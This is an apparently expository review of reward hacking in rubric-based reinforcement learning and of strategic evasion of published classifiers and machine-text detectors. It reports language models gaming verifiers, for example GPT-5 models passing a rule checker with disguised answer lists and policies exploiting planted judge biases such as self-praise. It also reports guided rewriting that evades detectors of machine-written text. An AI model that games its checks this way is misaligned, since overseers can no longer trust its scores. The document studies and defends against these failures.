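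In each run, one model, the training verifier, supplied all the rewards. A panel of stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers by the same criteria but had no part in training. Any gap between the panel's reward and the verifier's therefore comes from how they applied the rubric. The weaker of the two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

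Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off, so wrong marks were accumulating. This share therefore didn't rise simply because the policy ran out of real improvements, which would have left mostly random errors among the new marks. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its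 gain. Wrong marks rose similarly in medical runs that used GPT-4o-mini to train policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong marks into three kinds. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer provided only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for content that was missing or that it had inferred. In the other 29%, it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

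Readability helped with this diagnosis because each criterion had its own mark and explanation, which let the researchers find and group the errors. With only an overall score, they would have known just that two judges disagreed. But they also needed the panel, because the rubric's text does not show how a particular judge will misapply it.

Some of the marks that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may also have been correct. On separate answers that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (macro-F1 scores of about 80, compared with 79 to 81). GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less, at 75 to 76, so the contrast between the two verifiers is more reliable.

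The researchers also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, it stopped shrinking midway through training, while the verifier's reward was still rising.

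#### Failures that no criterion mentions

To study the second cause, the researchers compared the original model with the policy that GPT-OSS-120B had trained on medical prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The table shows how the panel's scores changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

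| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that required the judge to check whether something was true, or that penalised unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

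The judges' instructions may exaggerate the decline. Judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower on factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their evidence linking the rubrics' imbalance to the decline is only correlational, and that they trained each configuration once.

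Anyone could have counted the two kinds of criteria before training. But a reviewer who checks criteria one at a time might approve every one of them, because the problem is what the list leaves out.

### A transparent checker that accepted lists

Even a checker with exact rules can leave out part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the trains and confirmed that it labeled every one correctly.

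Some models instead listed the answers, stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The checker accepted the list because it produces the right labels. GPT-5 disguised one such list as a rule by stating that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or any of several other individually named cars.

To catch these answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars without changing their properties, then applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. The table covers the 250 hardest of 1,000 tasks.

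| Model | Passed with old and new names | Passed only with the old names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about 77% of these tasks under the original checker, and GPT-5 only 50%. More reasoning also led to more lists. GPT-5 mini produced none in the 1,000 tasks at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

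Helff and colleagues found no lists in the outputs of models that they believe were trained without reinforcement learning against automatic checkers. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models that did have this training also produced no lists. Their controlled experiment gives better evidence that the checker can cause the problem. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. For the copy trained with the original checker, scores under the two checks separated after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero for the other copy.

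Renaming prevented this shortcut because the researchers could state exactly which changes should not affect a general rule. It would not catch every evasion, since a policy could describe each eastbound train by its full set of properties instead of its name, and that list would still work after renaming.

Developers can also look for such gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) feeds test cases directly to rule-based verifiers to find defects. In one example, a code checker accepts printed output as proof that a program works. Access to a checker's rules should make such tests easier to design, but someone still has to think of the inputs that the rules handle badly.

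### Judges with planted biases

With a language-model judge, the flaw may not appear in any written rule. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study such flaws under controlled conditions. One judge scores each answer by the rubric, and a second checks for a planted preference. The policy receives

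reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the favoured property and 0 otherwise. The researchers can track the two parts separately, which is impossible with a judge's natural biases.

Qwen3 4B was trained on instruction following and on health questions, with one of four planted preferences in each run: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit the preference for blessings in instruction following or for the format in health questions, perhaps because answers with those features were too rare at first.

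Hacking began at widely different points in training. To explain this, Wang and colleagues examined the first 60 steps, before any hacking occurred, and calculated an odds ratio. This is the odds that a successful answer has the favoured property, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the property is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
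|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy found a shortcut sooner when that shortcut was correlated with good answers. This comes from only six runs, but it is worrying because a property that often accompanies good answers is also the easiest for reviewers to mistake for a sign of quality.

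The hacking substantially lowered performance in some runs. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the self-praising policy scored 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the policy that learned self-praise from instruction following scored 10.5, while the one trained without bias scored 8.5. A benchmark with a language-model judge can evidently miss the problem, possibly because the judge also favors self-praise.

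A reviewer who read only the rubrics would find nothing wrong in any of these runs, but the training record was more useful. The researchers gave a language-model agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, counted how often the pattern appeared and narrowed down when it began. The best version's estimates differed from the reference starting points by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

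This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that no one can tell from a training record alone whether a verifier accepted wrong answers, because the agent also relied on its own idea of a good answer. Self-praise is also easy to recognise as irrelevant. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Scoring criteria in groups

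*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether the weighted sum itself is the problem. It divides a rubric into groups and awards a group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the chest pain example, one group could contain the critical criterion and two easy ones, worth 9 points, and the other the remaining three easy ones, worth 6. An answer that meets only the easy criteria then scores 6/15 instead of 10/15, while one that meets only the first group's criteria scores 9/15. However, an answer that meets only the critical criterion and one easy one scores zero, even though it gives the most important advice.

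The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. It also gives each group a failure clause, which states something the answer must not do, such as delay urgent care.

In the paper, Qwen3 4B was trained on medical prompts and evaluated on HealthBench with two measures. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

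| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Shorter answers did hardly any better, so length was not the main cause. Reweighting the criteria did not help, although giving the critical criterion a weight of 11 would reverse the order in the chest pain example.

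Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This supports the paper's argument against Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute a similar decline to missing criteria, but the two explanations are compatible. Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's, and the paper finds that the policy still gains from adding unrequested material.

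Partial credit for each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion in the group to hold, and so did a single overall score for the whole list, so the results do not show that the stricter rule is necessary. Under all of these schemes, no criterion earns points on its own. They also give a reviewer less to inspect, because ProRubric's judge returns one verdict per group and the overall score does not show which criteria an answer failed. Separate marks made the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment easy to trace, but adding them up gave the policy an incentive to collect the marks that were easy to earn.

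Outside medicine, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria matters in science too.

#### Finding the incentive before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains the clearest example of a warning sign that appeared before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much the reward changed, in points out of 100.

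| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so smaller changes in reward mean little. Under the weighted sum, a policy could raise its reward by deleting the key advice and naming one extra item. Developers could also test an opaque reward model by editing answers, but readable criteria help them choose which edits to try.

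During training, separate scores for each rubric dimension can also help find hacking that a rising total reward hides. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses them this way and reports that rebalancing the dimensions reduces rubric hacking in chat, science and medicine.

### Dropping criteria at random

Another remedy is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

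In the chest pain example, keeping three of the six criteria at random retains the critical one half the time. The answer that recommends an ambulance scores higher than the one that meets only the easy criteria when the critical criterion is kept, and lower when it is dropped. The full rubric always favours the answer without the ambulance. With dropout, neither answer has an advantage on average in a GRPO group of just these two, so dropout weakens the incentive to leave out the ambulance without creating an incentive to recommend it.

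The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to other benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
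| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points with dropout. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models, and dropping half the criteria did not improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average medical score. Each condition had only one run.

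Dropout needs criteria that are scored separately, but nobody has to understand them. Their wording becomes useful when several criteria require nearly the same thing, because the remaining ones can still reward the same behaviour after one is dropped. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group together, which improved Claude's scores further on both tasks at every model size. This is the same solution as removing a whole feature block so that a proxy feature can't take over from a deleted one.

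The researchers also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most. Its average medical score was 27.0, worse than with no intervention. They suspect the method increased pressure on exactly the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and these rubrics can have serious gaps. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested model-written rubrics on tasks where the evidence does not support the requested conclusion and an honest answer must say so. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, the best rubric generator failed 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed. Because the tasks were selected this way, 36% is a poor estimate of how often rubric generators fail in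 general.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps by attacking each rubric before training. Their system, RubricArmor, has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

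On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best other method. When a model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them, the average was 71.7%. Reading a rubric and imagining what could go wrong was therefore much less effective than writing a bad answer, at least when a language model did the reading.

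Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Their method also does little to address compensation, because it counts an attack only if the answer gets full marks. The chest pain answer with 10 of 15 points would not count, although training could still favour it.

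### Repairing the rubric during training

Other gaps appear only in the answers that a policy learns to write. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a criterion that requires asking where a patient lives. A judge marked it as met by an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions. To see how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and removed everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited when intact, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. The researchers could run this test because the criteria were readable, so they knew what to delete.

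In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and has evidence for it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 gets 0 for that criterion. At the end of each training stage, the system rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often fails. It accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out answers and preserves the original requirement.

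MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models, compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. Part of this gain may be possible without changing the rubric, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, came within 2 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA for all three models. Each result comes from a single training run.

The changes make the reward harder to audit. During training, the system revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy using only the final rubric, its accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 8.8 to 9.0. The full method reached 13.0, and ordinary GRPO reached 10.6. The final rubric is therefore a poor guide to what the policy learned from. An auditor would need every version of the criteria and weights, and the answers that prompted each change.

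## Whether disclosing the features helps people evade the verifier

Auditors need to see a verifier's features, but a confidentiality agreement can keep those features private. Publishing them also gives them to anyone who wants to evade the verifier. A student accused of handing in machine-written work needs an explanation of that one verdict in order to contest it, which is a level of access between a confidential audit and full publication.

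### Which feature an evader changes first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models evasion as a game. A developer publishes a classifier, and a person who knows it decides whether to change their features, at a cost. Passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −1, so a person the classifier would reject will change their features to pass if the change costs less than 2. In the paper's opening example, a school admits students partly based on the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

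Suppose that a publisher's verifier accepts articles with at least 5 points, and a draft has 3.

| Feature | Points for each | Cost of adding one | Points per unit of cost | Cost of gaining 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from an expert | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Claim that a cited source supports | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The writer adds four headings, because an evader looks for the feature with the most weight per unit of effort needed to change it. That can be the feature with the smallest weight, which a reviewer who checks only the largest weights would miss. Even a draft with no points could pass with ten headings, which take a total effort of 1 to add.

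The publisher could give headings less weight. Hardt and colleagues study a simple case in which each version of a text takes a fixed amount of effort, and changing one version into another takes the difference. They prove that, in this case, no published rule does better than one that scores texts by effort alone. In the example, a heading would then earn a tenth as much as a supported claim instead of a quarter. The publisher would also have to set the threshold 2 units above the effort required for the least demanding draft worth accepting, because writers will spend almost 2 units of effort to pass. Writers whose good drafts fall just below the threshold would also have to spend effort revising them.

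Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and predicted, for example, whether they had high incomes. The researchers measured how hard each phone habit was to change by paying participants to change it. They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as a given type, and told only some participants how the classification worked.

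Disclosure reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for standard models, and by about 8% for models that accounted for the measured difficulty of changing each feature. People found it easier to change outgoing messages and calls than incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found simple statistics, such as average call length, easier to change than complex ones, such as the variation in call length. This is a problem for readable verifiers, because the simple definitions that help auditors also make the verifier easier to evade.

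### When disclosure makes the work better

Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by how well it sorts people as they were before they changed anything, so every change counts as gaming. But a writer who adds a supported claim has improved the article. If the publisher removed headings from the verifier's features, adding a supported claim would become the easiest way to pass, and disclosing the features would encourage writers to do that.

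Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a published rule can get people to make the effort an evaluator wants. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating adds more points per hour than studying. If both count equally, studying adds 4 points an hour in total, while cheating and copying each add 3.

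In general, whether a grading scheme can get students to study depends on how long each route to the same marks takes. Replacing an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so a suitable scheme can make studying worthwhile. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, they could replace an hour of studying in a total of 48 minutes, and no scheme that rewards higher marks could get students to study. For a verifier, this favours features that take less effort to raise together by doing the job properly than to fake one by one.

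Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a weighted sum of the features can bring about the desired effort whenever any rule that rewards higher feature values can. So in their model, a developer who chooses a readable linear verifier over a more complicated one can still encourage the same effort. The developer does need to know how each kind of effort affects the features.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) counts a person's response to a criterion as improvement if it raises the quality being judged, and as gaming if it changes only the verdict. Predicting which will follow from disclosure requires knowing whether the feature causes the quality. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, publishing the criterion improves the applicants.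 If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, publishing it leads applicants to contribute more without becoming better programmers.

A feature that is only a sign of quality can still lead to improvement when faking the sign is harder than producing the quality. For example, passing a test suite doesn't make a program correct, but if the tests are thorough and hard to tamper with, writing a correct program may be the easiest way to pass them. A reviewer therefore has to ask both what causes quality and how much effort each change would take.

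Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also determine which variables cause which. Observational data usually can't establish this, so even a large collection of good and bad answers will not generally show whether publishing a feature would improve answers or only disguise bad ones. To find out, the developer needs experiments or knowledge of the task.

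This makes it particularly risky to publish the features used by detectors of machine-written text. A writer can fix an unsupported answer by adding the right evidence, but editing a machine-written text doesn't change who wrote it. A student who sees the feature list could write the essay unaided, but editing the machine's essay will usually take less work.

### The case against secrecy

People trying to evade the verifier may learn its features even if they are kept secret. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

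Secrecy can also make the verdicts less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess of the rule − error when they respond to the true rule

Suppose a lender's applicants are creditworthy if their original score is above 0, and each can raise their score by any amount less than 2. A lender that expects this sets the cutoff at 2. If the cutoff is public, creditworthy applicants raise their scores to 2 and nobody else can reach it.

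Suppose the bar is 2 but secret, and applicants guess that it is 1.8. Those who start below 1.8 raise their scores only to 1.8, and those between 1.8 and 2 think they have already passed. The lender then rejects every creditworthy applicant who started below 2. A guess of 2.2 does less harm, because it puts off only the creditworthy applicants who started below 0.2. Both guesses are off by 0.2, but the number of wrong rejections can be far larger than the number of people whose scores lie between the guess and the true bar.

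Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy makes a classifier less accurate whenever the share of people whose verdicts it changes is more than twice the classifier's error rate when public. They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending platform. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved were rejected. When applicants had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. People with few social connections would do worst, because they would see the fewest decisions.

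This result applies to a classifier whose developer has raised the threshold because they expect people to know the rule. Developers fitted most of the verifiers in the previous sections to ordinary text without raising the threshold, so people who leave their text alone lose nothing by not knowing the rule. For these verifiers, the 23% loss in Kenya is probably the better guide to the effect of publishing the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also show, with artificial data, that the price of opacity can be negative.

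Later results are mixed. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that hiding the current classifier can backfire when people respond to an average of past ones. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that just revealing whether a model has a defence can make it less secure against inputs that attackers develop on another model.

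Partial disclosure may sometimes work better than full secrecy or full disclosure. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which a classifier that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate and a fully public one that anticipated it was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when people faced two possible classifiers instead of one, and to 99.2% with three. A developer could show auditors the exact weights and tell the public only the range of rules in use. However, a result on artificial data is little evidence that this would work for text.

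Keeping the features secret doesn't protect a verifier from a policy that trains against it, because the policy can learn from scores alone. In the CHERRL experiments, for example, policies learned to exploit hidden preferences from only a total reward. People who can submit many texts and see exact scores can learn in the same way, but they learn much less from each attempt if they see only whether the text passed.

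### Rewriting text with and without the feature list

Dugan and colleagues tested how much their detectors' feature lists help someone disguise machine-written text. They had Gemini rewrite 2,500 machine-written documents from each collection, giving it different amounts of information. The table shows the share of initially detected documents that the detector classified as human after rewriting. The peer-review detectors are the ones trained to recognise Llama's reviews.

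| Text and detector | Generic rewriting | Guided by well-known signs of machine text | Guided by the feature list, once | Guided by the feature list, repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text, features of the fine-tuned detector | 8.7% | 20.7% | 34.2% | 63.2% |
| General text, original Gemma, existing autoencoders | 5.3% | 12.6% | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| General text, original Gemma, further-trained autoencoders | 6.3% | 11.1% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
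| Peer reviews, features of the fine-tuned detector | 0.6% | 30.9% | 62.5% | 97.1% |
| Peer reviews, original Gemma, existing autoencoders | 0.6% | 15.2% | 23.0% | 59.7% |
| Peer reviews, original Gemma, further-trained autoencoders | 0.1% | 13.2% | 3.4% | 21.8% |

Generic rewriting changed at most 8.7% of verdicts. Dugan and colleagues say repeated guided rewriting succeeds 60% to 100% of the time, but the rates in their full results, which include detectors of GPT-4o's reviews, range from 20% to 97%.

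They also take the high figures as a sign that the lists are nearly complete. If a detector relied heavily on features missing from its list, removing the listed ones would seldom change its verdict. The amount of editing does not explain the difference, since repeated guided rewriting changed 11% to 38% of the words and generic rewriting changed 14% to 24%.

Dugan and colleagues call this suggestive rather than definitive. One reason for caution is that a rewrite can also change features that are not on the list. Another is that a verdict changes as soon as the score crosses the threshold, even if much of the evidence remains. For the fine-tuned detector on general text, the AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so most rewritten documents still scored above most human ones. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more human writers.

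The last column overstates the danger of publishing a list of features and weights. The rewriter saw which features mattered most in each document and got a new analysis after every failed attempt. An evader would need continuing access to the detector's explanations to get this information, which a published list does not provide. Dugan and colleagues also did not run the same test on the opaque detector, so it is unclear how much of the rewriter's success came from readable features and how much from repeated attempts.

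Comparing the two middle columns is the fairest way to measure what the features add, although even a single guided rewrite used an analysis of the particular document. The feature list beat well-known signs of machine text on seven of the nine detectors (the nine include those for GPT-4o's reviews), by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. This advantage is much smaller than the gap between the first and last columns, which suggests that developers should worry more about offering unlimited explanations of new texts than about publishing definitions. A student who contests a verdict needs an explanation only of the essay that was judged, so explaining every later draft is unnecessary for that purpose.

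The two exceptions are the peer-review detectors with further-trained autoencoders. According to Dugan and colleagues, these detectors resist evasion because their evidence is spread over about 150 features, too many for a short list to capture. An evader has to make many small changes that each help only a little. This spread also makes the detectors harder to audit, because a reviewer who reads the same short list misses most of the reasons for the verdict.
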